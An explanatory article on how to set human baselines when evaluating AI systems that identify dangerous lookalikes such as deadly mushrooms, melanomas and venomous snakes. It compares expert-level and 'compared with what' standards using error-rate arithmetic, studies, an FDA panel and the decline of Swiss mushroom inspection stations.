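# Human Baselines for AI Identification of Dangerous Lookalikes

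## Dangerous lookalikes and how identification errors are counted

A dangerous lookalike is a harmful item that people can mistake by eye for a harmless one, or the reverse. Death caps resemble edible mushrooms, some melanomas resemble ordinary moles, and white tablets of different drugs can look identical. Mushroom inspectors, dermatologists and pharmacists train to tell such things apart, but many people now photograph the item and ask an AI system instead. To judge whether a system is good enough to rely on, evaluators usually compare it with a human baseline, which is the performance of a defined group of people on the same task.

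In July 2026, a family in Guizhou, in south-west China, used an AI to check whether some wild mushrooms were edible. According to 张 (2026), in *极其不靠谱！用AI技术识别蘑菇是否有毒风险很高* (the title begins "Extremely unreliable!"), a report from the state broadcaster CCTV, the AI answered "non-toxic", the family cooked the mushrooms, and all three of them were poisoned. In the same report, Wang Shouxian, who runs a research station for edible fungi, describes a pair of white lookalikes. One is a deadly *Amanita*, with a ring round the stem and a cup at its base. The other is the white termite mushroom, an edible species with no ring and a long false root that reaches down into an insect nest. A phone picture can easily leave out the ring and the base, and show only the white cap and stem that both species have.

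The mistake then stays hidden for hours. Deadly *Amanita* species contain amatoxins, which attack the liver, and the first symptoms appear after eight to ten hours on average, according to *Amatoxin Intoxication and Wild Mushroom Poisoning* (Dimitrova, Cherneva and colleagues, 2026). Vomiting and diarrhoea follow for up to two days. The patient then seems to recover while the damage to the liver and kidneys continues. The radio report *700 intoxications aux champignons depuis septembre* (Landais, 2026) said that ANSES, the French food and health safety agency, had counted 700 cases of mushroom poisoning between September and 21 October 2026, and warned listeners not to ask ChatGPT about their harvest. That count covers all mushroom poisonings, whether or not an AI was involved.

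Four standards have been proposed for when a forager may rely on an AI's identification. The first requires the AI to make no more errors than experts, such as mycologists or certified mushroom inspectors. The second compares the AI with whoever would otherwise decide, often the forager alone with a field guide. The third is stricter and allows no dangerous errors. The fourth sets a fixed limit on the harm that errors may cause, regardless of how well people perform.

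### Misses, alarms and the true answer

An identification can be wrong in two ways. A dangerous miss is a harmful item cleared as harmless, as when a forager eats a poisonous *Amanita*. A false alarm is a harmless item flagged as harmful, as when a forager throws away an edible mushroom. In *FungiTastic*, a test collection built from Danish fungus records, Picek, Janoušková and colleagues (2024) describe a dangerous miss as potentially lethal and a false alarm as meaning, at worst, "an empty basket".

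The terms "false negative" and "false positive" cause confusion here because they depend on what the tester is looking for. A dermatologist looks for melanoma, so a missed melanoma is a false negative. Picek and colleagues look for edibility, so they call the same kind of mistake, a poisonous mushroom taken for an edible one, a "false positive edible mushroom".

Counting either error requires knowing what the item really was. The reference standard is the method used to find this out, such as a biopsy for a mole, DNA for a mushroom, or sometimes the verdict of an expert panel. *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies* describes the typical design, in which researchers apply the test under study and the reference standard to the same participants within a set time and compare the results. *A network system for the prevention and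 treatment of mushroom poisoning* describes a similar approach in a poisoning network in Yunnan, where mycologists look at pictures in a WeChat group and send doctors a preliminary name, and a national institute later confirms the species by molecular testing.

Such confirmation is rare outside research and well-run networks. The Swiss emergency-department study *Mushroom Poisoning* cites earlier work in which investigators established the exact species for only 5 to 27 percent of poisoned patients. Error rates therefore have to come mostly from test sets, where the correct species is already known. FungiTastic includes a test set of 2,041 observations of 725 species, with labels based on DNA sequencing.

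### A thousand mushrooms

Suppose foragers submit 1,000 mushrooms, 20 deadly and 980 safe. Prevalence is the share of harmful items among all those examined, here 2 percent. Sensitivity is the share of harmful items that the tool flags. Specificity is the share of harmless items that it passes. Accuracy, which advertisements tend to quote, is the share of all answers that are right.

| Tool | Sensitivity | Specificity | Dangerous misses | False alarms | Accuracy |
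|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls everything edible | 0% | 100% | 20 | 0 | 98% |
| Flags many, passes most | 95% | 80% | 1 | 196 | 80.3% |
| Calls everything deadly | 100% | 0% | 0 | 980 | 2% |

If 20 of 1,000 mushrooms are deadly, a tool that calls every mushroom edible is 98 percent accurate but misses all 20 deadly ones. A tool with 95 percent sensitivity and 80 percent specificity catches 19 of the 20 and wrongly rejects 196 of the 980 safe mushrooms. Its accuracy is almost 18 points lower, but a sensible forager would still prefer it. A tool that calls every mushroom deadly avoids dangerous misses only by rejecting all 980 safe ones.

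A forager holding one cleared mushroom wants a slightly different number, the chance that this mushroom is deadly. The 95/80 tool clears 785 mushrooms (784 safe, 1 deadly), so the chance is 1 in 785, compared with 1 in 50 for a mushroom picked at random from the pile. In a wood where 200 of every 1,000 mushrooms are deadly, the same tool misses 10 deadly mushrooms and clears 650 in total. The chance rises to 1 in 65 because the prevalence is higher, even though the tool's sensitivity and specificity are unchanged.

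Even that assumption is optimistic. *Has the quality of reporting improved since it became mandatory to use the Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy?* warns that the two measures "are not fixed values" and depend on the circumstances of the study. A tool that reached 95 percent on sharp pictures of whole specimens may do much worse on caps photographed from above.

Developers can also trade one error for the other. Many systems compute a score and give a warning when it reaches a chosen cut-off. A lower cut-off means fewer dangerous misses and more false alarms. For this reason, the STARD 2015 checklist for studies of medical tests, whose 30 items *PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts* summarises, includes defining the cut-offs.

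A comparison between an AI and people therefore needs both sensitivity and specificity for each. Dimitrova and colleagues cite a Chinese study that reports them, although its task was sorting mushroom-poisoning patients by risk, not identifying mushrooms. Among 245 test patients, a statistical model reached a sensitivity of 0.93 and a specificity of 0.79, compared with 0.86 and 0.66 for the physicians' own assessments. The margins of uncertainty on sensitivity overlapped, at 0.81 to 0.99 for the model and 0.72 to 0.95 for the physicians. Because the model scored higher on both measures, nobody had to decide which error was worse. If it had done better on one and worse on the other, the verdict would have depended on a harm ratio, the number of false alarms that someone judges as bad as one dangerous miss.

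Another possible response is abstention, which means declining to name or clear an item when unsure. *What plant is that?*, a test of plant-identification apps on British species, concluded that apps could replace botanists in rigorous work only if developers eliminated errors or the apps flagged uncertain identifications. FungiTastic provides an "unknown" label for species absent from a model's training data.

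A tool's reported sensitivity depends on how evaluators count abstentions. Suppose the 95/80 tool declines to answer on 100 of the 1,000 mushrooms, and the only deadly mushroom among them is the one it would have cleared. Dangerous misses drop to zero. Sensitivity is 19 out of 19, or 100 percent, if the evaluator leaves out the unanswered cases, and 19 out of 20, or 95 percent, if they are kept in. Neither figure shows that foragers got no answer for 100 mushrooms.

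### Naming the species and judging the danger

The forager asked whether the mushroom was edible, and most systems answer that by first identifying the species. The experts in the CCTV report explain that the AI compares the photograph with labelled pictures and then attaches the toxicity recorded for the best match. In *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models*, Ghosh, Zhang and Schmidt (2026) argue that a model must get the species right before it can reason about toxicity, and that mistaking a destroying angel (another deadly white *Amanita*) for a white button mushroom could kill someone. They also found that general visual skill is a poor guide to how well a model identifies species. Two models averaged nearly the same on general image-question tests, about 48 percent, but scored 77.3 and 58.1 percent when they had to tell similar categories apart.

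A model can correctly tell a forager that a find is safe to eat without determining which of two edible species it is. A wrong name does no harm when both species are safe to eat, but it does the worst harm when it confuses an edible species with a deadly one. Species accuracy and danger accuracy are therefore separate measures, and a system can be good at one and mediocre at the other.

Choosing a mushroom-recognition model by species accuracy can mean choosing one that does worse at separating poisonous species from edible ones. *Overview of FungiCLEF 2024* (Picek, Šulc and Matas) describes a yearly contest in which entrants must recognise species and also minimise confusion between poisonous and edible ones. *Fine-Grained Classification for Poisonous Fungi Identification with Transfer Learning* (Chiu, Heil and colleagues, 2024) lists scores on the public test images. The winning entry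 named 70.8 percent of specimens correctly, with a penalty of 0.070 for poisonous-edible confusion, where lower is better. The paper's own model, which the organisers scored after the contest had closed, named 79.0 percent correctly, but its penalty was 0.165, more than twice as high.

A study of snake identification shows a cruder version of the same split. *Digital Health Apps and Web-Based Platforms to Support the Prevention and Management* (Hosemann, Gries and colleagues, 2026) tested three identification apps on 24 photographs, two for each of 12 venomous species.

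- Frog Identifier Reptile ID named 13 snakes correctly and gave 9 the name of a different venomous species. It labelled one non-venomous and failed to detect a snake in the last picture. That is 54 percent on species and 92 percent on danger.
- Snake ID – reptile identifier named 2 correctly, gave 7 a wrong venomous name, labelled 10 non-venomous and detected no snake in 5. Its species score is 8 percent and its danger score 38 percent.
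- AI.Nature returned no result for any picture, so it made no dangerous misses and was no use to anyone.

The test used 24 pictures, a very small sample. Every snake was venomous, so the test could not measure false alarms, and an app that labeled every photograph "venomous" would have had a perfect danger score. Mistaking one venomous species for another can also cause harm, because a doctor may need to know the species to choose an antivenom.

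A chemical test can detect some mushroom poisons without first identifying the species. *Lateral flow immunoassay (LFIA) for the detection of lethal amatoxins from mushrooms* presents a rapid test and recommends it particularly for *Amanita*, a genus with both choice edibles and deadly species. The test detects only amatoxins, so a mushroom that tests negative could still contain other poisons.

Even a correct name does not always establish whether a mushroom is dangerous. *Toxic Potential of Traditionally Consumed Mushroom Species* describes the toxicity of some mushrooms that people have long eaten as a "controversial continuum", so there is no clear line between harmful and harmless to score answers against. Test designers still have to draw one. Picek and colleagues label every non-edible species in FungiTastic as poisonous, reasoning that such species can also cause serious illness.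 Under that rule, calling a merely unpalatable mushroom edible counts as a dangerous miss. A narrower definition of "poisonous" would produce fewer misses from the same answers.

### Whose performance counts as human

A claim that an app "matches human performance" does not specify which humans. The baseline could be the best, average or worst expert in a group, a panel that votes or confers, a trained amateur such as a keen member of a mushroom society, or a lay user, who has no training. Each may have worked from a photograph or from the object itself, so there are at least a dozen possible baselines for one mushroom.

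Whether an AI beats the experts can depend on which expert it is compared with. In *Assessing the Validity and Impact of Remote Digital Image Reading in Fungal Diagnostics*, five people with mycology training read the same 474 microscope images of fungi, and their accuracy ranged from 76 to 92 percent. An AI with 85 percent accuracy would have beaten the least accurate reader and lost to the most accurate. Using the top reader as the baseline is also a problem, because the best of five scores is partly luck and would probably drop on new images.

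Panels raise a different difficulty because they often supply the reference standard as well. *Danish Fungi 2020* (Picek, Šulc and colleagues, 2021) describes how the Atlas of Danish Fungi labels its records. A member proposes a species, other members' agreement adds to a reliability score, and the atlas approves the name at 80 points out of 100, though a small group of taxonomic experts can overrule it at any time. An AI tested against those labels can at best tie with the people who made them, because it is marked wrong whenever it disagrees with them, even if it is right. Only an independent method such as DNA analysis can show that the AI has done better than the panel.

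Viewing conditions also affect people's scores. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked 153 participants questions about pictures from ten general AI test sets, with no special focus on mushrooms or medicine. People were right 66.9 percent of the time when they saw each picture for 80 milliseconds and read the question afterwards, and 81.0 percent when they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Of 20 AI models, 13 beat the human score for brief viewing, but only 6 beat the score for unlimited viewing.

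Readers can seldom tell from published reports which kind of human is meant. Kang and colleagues checked 101 reports that introduced such test sets and found no human baseline in 52 of them; about 28 more gave a human score but not the number of people it was based on. *BetterBench* (2024), a scheme for grading AI tests, gives full marks on this point only to tests that explain how they measured human performance, and it expects them to specify whether the group was average or expert. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological capabilities, asks for the number of participants, the time they had and any important difference between their test and the AI's.

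The choice between photograph and object needs particular care with mushrooms, because an expert with the specimen in hand can dig out the base, look for the ring and take a spore print. But experts also work from photographs. *A retrospective evaluation of mushroom ingestions in 421 dogs in Norway (2011–2022)* describes a mycologist on contract to the national poisons centre who has ten minutes to respond to a call and identifies mushrooms from phone photographs and a description of the habitat and area. That is a realistic expert baseline for a photo app if the app also gets the description. Similar information helped a model in *Danish Fungi 2020*, where adding habitat, month and the material on which the fungus grew raised accuracy by about three percentage points over the photograph alone.

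## The case for holding AI to expert standards

People who want AI to meet expert standards argue that a tool that names a species or a diagnosis is doing an expert's job, and that its users will treat the answer as expert advice. When the AI told the family in Guizhou that their mushrooms were "non-toxic", it gave the kind of answer a mushroom inspector gives, and the family had asked because they couldn't check for themselves. If regulators let such tools be less reliable than experts, proponents argue, bad advice will spread because users will trust it as they would an expert's.

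In *Governing A.I.'s Professional Advice*, the legal scholar Haupt (2019) argues for holding AI to expert standards when it gives professional advice of any kind. Clients go to a doctor or lawyer because they lack knowledge, so they also cannot tell good advice from bad. The law therefore regulates the adviser, who needs a licence, owes the client loyalty and is liable for malpractice. Haupt would start from the same rules for AI advice, because the client depends on it just as much.

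A disclaimer does not remove the problem. Haupt's *Artificial Professional Advice* discusses Dr. A.I., a medical-advice tool for Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, whose small print stated that it "is not a doctor". Haupt expected people to consult it anyway. A website may list several possible conditions, but someone who hears a single spoken answer may assume it is correct. A forager may likewise assume that a mushroom app's top suggestion is correct.

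### The FDA panel on skin cancer apps

In July 2022 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked an advisory panel how accurate skin lesion analysers should be. These devices, some of them phone apps, use algorithms to look for skin cancer. In the transcript, FDA's *General and Plastic Surgery Devices Panel* (2022), the dermatologist Paula Bourelly argued that a device for lay users should be at least as good as a dermatologist, because it "may be the last step for the patient". If the app finds no sign of cancer in a mole, the user will probably never show it to a specialist.

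Murad Alam, also a dermatologist, said that being "marginally better than a confused person" was not good enough. For melanoma he wanted a sensitivity of at least 95 percent and a specificity of 80 to 90 percent. He expected companies to market the apps aggressively and buyers to rely on the FDA's approval alone. Deneen Hesser, a melanoma survivor who represented patients, added that patients assume every approved tool is the gold standard.

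The panel did not settle on this view. According to the minutes (FDA, 2022), the chair summed up the discussion by saying that lay devices should meet essentially the same standards as devices for professionals. Alam added that some members wanted stricter standards, and others then disputed the stated consensus. FDA's *24 Hour Summary General and Plastic Surgery Devices Advisory Committee Meeting* (2022) reports that the panel favoured requiring evidence that a device improves its user's performance, with some assurance of safety. That is a different standard, since a device can improve a lay user's performance and still be far worse than a dermatologist.

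An FDA official, Binita Ashar, asked whether members were demanding high accuracy only because they feared that users would misunderstand the results. Veronica Rotemberg, a dermatologist at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, answered that the reason was melanoma's low prevalence in the general population. Her point holds for false alarms. Suppose an app with Alam's minimum figures, 95 and 80 percent, checks 10,000 moles.

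| Melanomas among 10,000 moles | False alarms per melanoma caught | Chance that a cleared mole is a melanoma |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (moles that a doctor already suspects) | about 2 | 1 in 145 |
| 10 (moles from the general public) | about 210 | 1 in 16,000 |

Low prevalence is thus a good reason to demand high specificity. Alam also took it as a reason to demand higher sensitivity, but the table does not support this, because a cleared mole is already much less likely to be dangerous when melanomas are rare.

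### Licensing an AI like a doctor

Some people who hold this view care about more than error rates. In January 2026 Utah allowed the company Doctronic to renew prescriptions by AI. According to Fortune (2026), the company said that its system matched clinicians' decisions 99.2 percent of the time. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) still urged the state to suspend the programme, in a letter that did not mention the figure. The board argued that every renewal needs a clinical reassessment, which only licensed practitioners may do, and that people with medical training should review such programmes before they start. The American College of Physicians (2026) then wrote to the board in support of strong safeguards and continued oversight by physicians. Renewing a prescription is not identification, but a board that reasons this way would presumably not accept a melanoma app on its error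 rate alone.

One proposal tries to satisfy both concerns by licensing AI systems as states license clinicians. Eric Bressman and three co-authors set it out in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in November 2025, and Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, summarises it in *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* An AI would take the equivalent of board examinations and then work under supervision at accredited centres. Its licence would list the functions it may perform and the patients it may serve. It would take updated tests every year, and a board could suspend it. Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent–But Effects Fade* reports that Alon Bergman, Zeke Emanuel and Bob Wachter endorse the idea, especially for systems that carry out tasks without human supervision.

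A licence implies a fairly modest baseline. Candidates have to reach the pass mark, and nobody asks them to beat the top scorer.

### What dermatologists ask for

Many dermatologists want AI to do more than meet a minimum standard. In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, Partridge, Janda and colleagues (2025) asked Australian dermatologists and trainees in 2024 what level of error they would accept from an AI when it supports a dermatologist's diagnosis and when non-specialist health workers use it to screen for melanoma.

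| Required performance | Decision support for dermatologists | Screening by non-specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the best dermatologist | 22.1% | 14.8% |
| Equal to the best | 30.3% | 23.0% |
| Better than the average | 18.0% | 23.8% |
| Equal to the average | 18.9% | 24.6% |
| Equal to the worst | 4.1% | 7.4% |
| No answer | 6.6% | 6.6% |

Just over half wanted the AI to be at least as good as the best dermatologist for decision support, and 38 percent wanted this for screening. Partridge and colleagues call the first result "a very high bar" that may limit the use of AI in diagnosis.

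The Australian survey respondents accepted a lower standard when the user was not a specialist, whereas the FDA panel wanted a higher one for devices that people use on their own. Respondents may have pictured a dermatologist checking the results, as in a screening programme that the same survey described, but no dermatologist checks the result when a phone app classifies someone's mole as harmless.

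An earlier survey found even higher demands. *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence* (Scheetz, Rothschild and colleagues, 2021) questioned 97 Australian dermatologists in 2019 and found that 63 percent wanted decision-support AI to be at least as good as the best dermatologists. That share fell to 52 percent by 2024, but the drop may mean little because both samples were small and eight people in the later one left the question blank.

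The surveys also do not show what dermatologists in general think, since only 13.2 percent responded in 2019 and 16.2 percent in 2024. Respondents chose among ranks, such as "equivalent to the best", without seeing an error rate for any of them. Three-quarters of the 2024 respondents rated their own knowledge of AI in dermatology as poor or fair.

Dermatologists' high standards for AI are more likely to come from concern about liability than from a wish to protect their jobs. In the 2019 survey, they ranked legal liability for machine error as their greatest concern, and a doctor who may have to answer for a tool's mistakes has good reason to want very few of them. In the 2024 survey, only 10 percent expected AI to replace dermatologists.

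### Worst, average, best or majority

Suppose five certified mushroom inspectors and an AI judge the same 100 deadly mushrooms, and all six mistake the same number of harmless mushrooms for deadly ones. The inspectors miss 2, 5, 6, 8 and 14 of the deadly mushrooms, an average of 7, and the AI misses 6.

| Baseline | Deadly mushrooms missed | Verdict on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Worst inspector | 14 | Passes |
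| Average inspector | 7 | Passes |
| Best inspector | 2 | Fails |
| Majority vote, if the inspectors' misses are unrelated | usually 0 | Fails |
| Majority vote, if their misses fall in the worst possible pattern | 10 | Passes |

The majority clears a deadly mushroom only when at least three of the five inspectors miss it. If their misses are unrelated, that happens with about one in 400 deadly mushrooms, so the panel beats its best member. In the worst pattern, 10 mushrooms are each missed by three inspectors, and the panel does worse than its average member. Evaluators therefore cannot tell from the members' individual scores how strict a panel baseline is.

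The argument from the expert's role supports holding AI to the standard of a competent expert rather than the best one. Haupt notes that malpractice law measures doctors against customary care, and she leaves open whether an AI adviser must do better than a human one. Other lawyers are still debating which standard to apply. Flenley (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and lawyers’ negligence*, asks whether an AI's legal work should meet the standard of a reasonably competent solicitor or a different one. Choi (2024), in *AI Malpractice*, asks whether the people who build AI models should owe a professional standard of care.

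Competence cannot mean the level of the worst practising expert, however. The worst inspector in the example checks only some of the mushrooms, while a popular app may check nearly all of them. If the AI took over equal shares of work from all five inspectors, the total number of misses would stay the same if it performed at their average level, but double if it performed at the worst inspector's level. The average is the lowest level at which replacing the experts does not add dangerous misses. AI may already meet this standard for melanoma. *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics* pooled studies in which AI had a sensitivity of 80.9 percent and dermatologists 78.6 percent, with almost equal specificity.

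Requiring an AI to match the best expert appeals to patients, who would all choose that expert if they could. But the top score depends partly on luck, and more so in a larger group. If five equally skilled inspectors would each miss 7 percent of deadly mushrooms in the long run, the luckiest of them will miss about 4 on average in a test of 100 deadly mushrooms. With twenty such inspectors, that average falls below 3. The AI would face a stricter standard just because the evaluators had recruited more people.

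Evaluators can avoid this by retesting the top scorer on new specimens, or by choosing a group in advance based on its training. *Human expertise or artificial intelligence?* grouped 17 dermatologists by training and gave them cases of nail disease. Residents diagnosed 58.3 percent correctly, board-certified dermatologists 70.8 percent and nail specialists 85.0 percent. Four general chatbots averaged 25.0 percent, below every group.

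The choice of comparison group mattered more in *Publicly Available Large Language Models for Trichoscopy*, a study of magnified images of hair and scalp. When an answer counted as right if any of the diagnoses offered was correct, Google's Gemini scored 62.5 percent, compared with 56.8 percent for residents and 80.3 percent for hair specialists. Only 15 dermatologists took part, five of them residents, so Gemini's lead over the residents could be due to chance.

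Real systems also differ from experts in how many false alarms they raise. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* found that an AI in an English hospital had a sensitivity of 95.3 percent, compared with 88.5 percent for dermatologists, but a smaller share of its alarms proved correct. For such cases, the biostatistician Steven Skates proposed to the FDA panel that the harm ratio come from dermatologists' own practice. He would estimate from earlier device trials how dermatologists trade missed cancers against false alarms, and then require the same trade-off from every device, whoever uses it.

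### When experts are unmeasured or out of reach

An expert baseline is useful only if someone knows how often the experts err. Supporters can reply that lay users' error rates are even less well known. Alam told the panel he was not sure what a layperson's baseline for finding melanoma was, or how anyone would show that it had improved. He preferred benchmarks that physicians agree on, though he conceded that these were somewhat arbitrary. But experts may agree on a figure that they could not reach themselves, and that figure is then a fixed limit on error rather than a comparison with humans. Testing experts and the AI on the same items answers the objection better, though it costs more. Rotemberg also wanted such tests in the setting where people will use the device. She thought the FDA's proposed thresholds, which came from dermatologists' performance, combined too many settings and populations.

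The objection that many users have no expert to turn to is harder to answer. Rotemberg pointed out that some patients have no access to a dermatologist, and she wanted to compare devices with the care people can get. The panel's chair, Hobart Harris, asked Skates whether he would turn down a device that doubled a non-specialist's diagnostic specificity but fell short of a dermatologist's performance. Skates replied that it "would have to get close to a dermatologist".

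Bourelly's worry about the last step is the best defence of that answer, because a tool can be better than its user and still do harm if it stops the user from seeking help. Whether it does harm depends on how many people would have sought help without it. Suppose an app catches 80 percent of melanomas, everyone it warns sees a dermatologist, and nobody it clears does. If 95 of every 100 people with a melanoma would have seen a dermatologist anyway, the app reduces that number to 80. If only 40 would have gone, the app doubles that number, and a rule that kept it off the market until it matched a dermatologist would mean 40 fewer people with a melanoma were examined.

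## The case for comparing AI with what people would otherwise do

Some people would rather judge an AI against what the user would have done without it than against an expert. Someone who found a mushroom might have guessed, checked a field guide, asked an online group, visited an inspector or left it in the wood. Someone with a mole might have had an appointment the next week, waited six months for one or never had the mole examined.

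Isaac Kohane, who chairs biomedical informatics at Harvard Medical School, wrote about this comparison in an October 2024 essay in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *Compared with What? Measuring AI against the Health Care We Have*. On Microsoft Research's podcast series *The AI Revolution in Medicine, Revisited*, he said that medicine has incredible technology and cures but very little primary care. Boston's biggest health system had closed its primary care practices to new patients, and even its own trainee doctors could not find a primary care physician. People who face a six-month wait photograph a rash and ask an AI what it is likely to be. In an earlier interview, which Shaywitz (2024) describes in *Attia and Kohane Examine What It Takes To Drive AI into Clinical Practice*, Kohane called this "better than no doctor for sure".

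Others have since made the same case. Rowe (2026), in *We hold AI health advice to a standard we've never applied*, points out that primary care doctors get 10 to 15 percent of diagnoses wrong, yet nobody warns patients away from them. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, argues in a new book that AI only has to be better than a system that already fails patients, according to KFF's *The Business of Health with Chip Kahn*. The 2026 introduction to *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI*, a Swedish survey project, makes the milder point that even modest accuracy can be worth having if it expands access to care.

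People without doctors have long relied on other sources of medical help. *Get In and Go* presents AI as the successor to Gunn's *Domestic Medicine*, a home manual that went through 234 editions in 90 years. Judging Gunn's book by whether it diagnosed as well as a physician would have made little sense, because people used it when they had no doctor.

### The argument step by step

1. Withholding a tool does not give its users an expert. They do whatever they would have done without it.
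2. Those choices cause some amount of harm, through missed dangers, false alarms and delay. The same people would suffer some other amount of harm if they had the tool.
3. If the harm is lower with the tool, keeping it off the market costs the difference, in health or in lives.
4. An expert's error rate matters to this sum only for users who would have reached an expert.

Suppose an app misses 20 of every 100 melanomas and a dermatologist misses 10, while people who decide for themselves miss 50. The app would fail an expert standard. Among 100 people with melanoma, withholding the app would lead to 30 more missed cases if they would all otherwise have decided for themselves, but 10 fewer if they would all have seen a dermatologist promptly. If 75 would have seen a dermatologist and 25 would have decided for themselves, 7.5 cases would be missed in the first group and 12.5 in the second,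 for a total of 20, the same as with the app.

The second step is a factual claim that can be false. *Medical artificial intelligence and the right to health* argues that patients can claim access to good AI tools as part of their right to health, but only where the tools significantly improve outcomes, because poor care can be worse than none. Kohane's "for sure" is an assumption about AI that needs evidence for each tool.

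*AI Isn't Ready for Your Patients*, by the doctor who writes as liminalmd, describes a trial in which participants received medical scenarios and had to decide whether to call an ambulance, book an appointment or stay at home. Some used commercial chatbots. The control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly Google, and did just as well. On that result, the chatbots failed the test in Kohane's argument, although no expert took part in the comparison.

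The verdict on an AI model can also reverse depending on which kind of doctor the patient would otherwise have seen. *In the search for the perfect prompt in medical AI queries* cites a meta-analysis of 83 studies in which earlier AI models diagnosed about as accurately as non-expert physicians but scored 15.8 points below experts. A patient who asked one of those models would have lost little accuracy if the alternative was a generalist, but a good deal if it was a specialist.

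Kohane's own account of where doctors are scarce makes the argument weaker for moles than for general medicine. He told Microsoft Research that the narrower a medical specialty is, the easier it is to turn into an AI, and that the broad judgement of a primary care doctor is the hardest to copy. Shaywitz reports that he also expected no shortage of future dermatologists in the United States. If he is right on both counts, AI will be best at the tasks for which Americans can most easily find an expert. Some people would still struggle to see a dermatologist, because they live far from one or because they need a referral and have no primary care doctor to write it.

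### A lay user's error rate is a different baseline

Testing lay users with a forced choice is a poor way to measure what people would do without AI, because outside the laboratory nobody has to choose. Suppose a researcher showed 100 people photographs of mushrooms and made them label each one "edible" or "deadly". Many of those who called a death cap edible would never eat a mushroom they could not name.

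The difference can determine whether a tool does good or harm. The example again uses 1,000 mushrooms, 20 of them deadly, and the tool with 95 percent sensitivity and 80 percent specificity. The figures for guessing are invented, and the inspector is assumed to make no mistakes.

| What the forager does | Deadly mushrooms eaten | Safe mushrooms thrown away |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the tool | 1 | 196 |
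| Guesses | 8 | 294 |
| Takes everything to an inspector | 0 | 0 |
| Eats nothing unfamiliar | 0 | 980 |

On both counts, the tool is better than guessing and worse than the inspector. A forager who would otherwise have eaten none of the mushrooms would, with the tool, eat 784 safe ones and one deadly one, and very few people would accept that trade. A study of lay users' error rates would show only the comparison with guessing, which is the most favorable to the tool.

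The same shortcut can make a mole app look worse than it is. People in a study look carefully at a picture of a mole because a researcher has asked them to, but at home they may not look at their own backs for years. Someone could score quite well in the study even though, without the app, nobody would notice a melanoma on their back.

### Decisions people can avoid

Someone with a changing mole can see a doctor, which takes time and money, or do nothing, which carries a risk that grows if the mole is a melanoma. Both options have drawbacks, so even an imperfect tool can improve on them.

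Someone who discards an unknown mushroom loses part of a dinner but eliminates the risk of being poisoned by it. The Swiss food safety office, BLV, similarly advises people who do not know mushrooms well to leave picking to specialists, and everyone else to have the whole harvest checked at an inspection station. If foragers followed that advice, an AI that cleared mushrooms for eating could give people more to eat but could not reduce the number of poisonings.

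Whether people can avoid a risky object depends on their situation as well as on the object. A historical talk by VAPKO, the Swiss association of official mushroom inspectors, describes someone who sent an inspector WhatsApp photographs of a mushroom that the whole family had eaten an hour before. The family could no longer throw it away and had to choose between going to hospital and waiting, so a quick, imperfect identification might have been better than none. A household that depends on wild food also loses food it needs when it discards a basket.

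Not everyone follows official advice, so the harm added by an AI's mistake depends on what people would have done without the AI. Three people were poisoned when the family in Guizhou ate mushrooms that an AI had called non-toxic. If the family would have thrown the mushrooms away had they not been able to ask, the AI's answer led to all three poisonings. If they would have eaten the mushrooms anyway, the AI failed to prevent the poisonings but did not add any.

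This leaves a disagreement about whether to count what people actually do or what they could easily do. Rowe takes the first view for health advice, comparing warnings against chatbots to preaching abstinence, which fails because people are already doing the thing. His case is strong for patients on a waiting list, since the warning offers them no alternative. With mushrooms, the warning comes with a safe option that is very easy to take. An evaluator who counts only actual behaviour will also approve worse apps for more reckless foragers, because even an app that kills some of them will pass if their own guesses are bad enough.

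### The shrinking network of Swiss inspectors

The alternative to AI can change quickly, as it has in Switzerland. Foragers there can take their mushrooms to an inspection station, where a trained person removes any poisonous ones. Swissinfo's *Fewer mushroom identification centres, more poisonings* reported about 350 stations, with 20 to 30 closing every year. Cantons and municipalities have not had to provide them since 1992, and some cut the post when the inspector retires to save money.

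VAPKO (2025) said that about a third of all stations had closed in 25 years and that some cantons have none left. If 350 stations remained after a third had closed, the average loss was about 7 a year, so the 20 to 30 closures a year in the other account must have been a bad stretch and not the long-run trend. Demand has meanwhile risen. In French-speaking Switzerland, the number of stations fell by 18 over 25 years while demand for checks rose 20 percent, according to VAPKO's historical talk.

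Even where a station exists, it may be open for only an hour or two a week. Maur, near Zurich, has no station, so Gemeinde Maur's *Die Pilzsaison beginnt* (2026) sends residents to neighbouring Egg, where an inspector checks mushrooms for free for an hour on Thursdays and Sundays, or by appointment. For the 2025 season, Gemeinde Stallikon's *Pilzkontrolle* listed half an hour on Wednesday, Saturday and Sunday evenings at one station, and told residents that no other station was responsible for them. A Stallikon forager who came home at six on a Sunday evening could take the mushrooms to a qualified inspector, but one who came home at eight could keep them until Wednesday, throw them out or use AI on a phone to identify them.

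An app can therefore do harm in a village with a station and good in one without, even if it is equally accurate in both. It does good in the second village only if foragers there would otherwise have guessed, since those who would have thrown their mushrooms away were already safe. Swissinfo reports that people in areas without a station send photographs to the association or post them on social media, which suggests that at least some take chances. Marionna Schlatter, an inspector and the association's spokeswoman, warned that this can be fatal.

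The alternative to a medical AI varies even more from place to place. According to *Facilitators and barriers to implementing AI-assisted diagnostic systems in primary healthcare services*, sub-Saharan Africa has 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, less than a tenth of the average in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In rural Bangladesh, more than 75 percent of people first turn to informal providers. A melanoma app that a regulator in Boston or Zurich would sensibly reject could be worth having in such places, if it works on local people's skin and they can get treatment after a warning.

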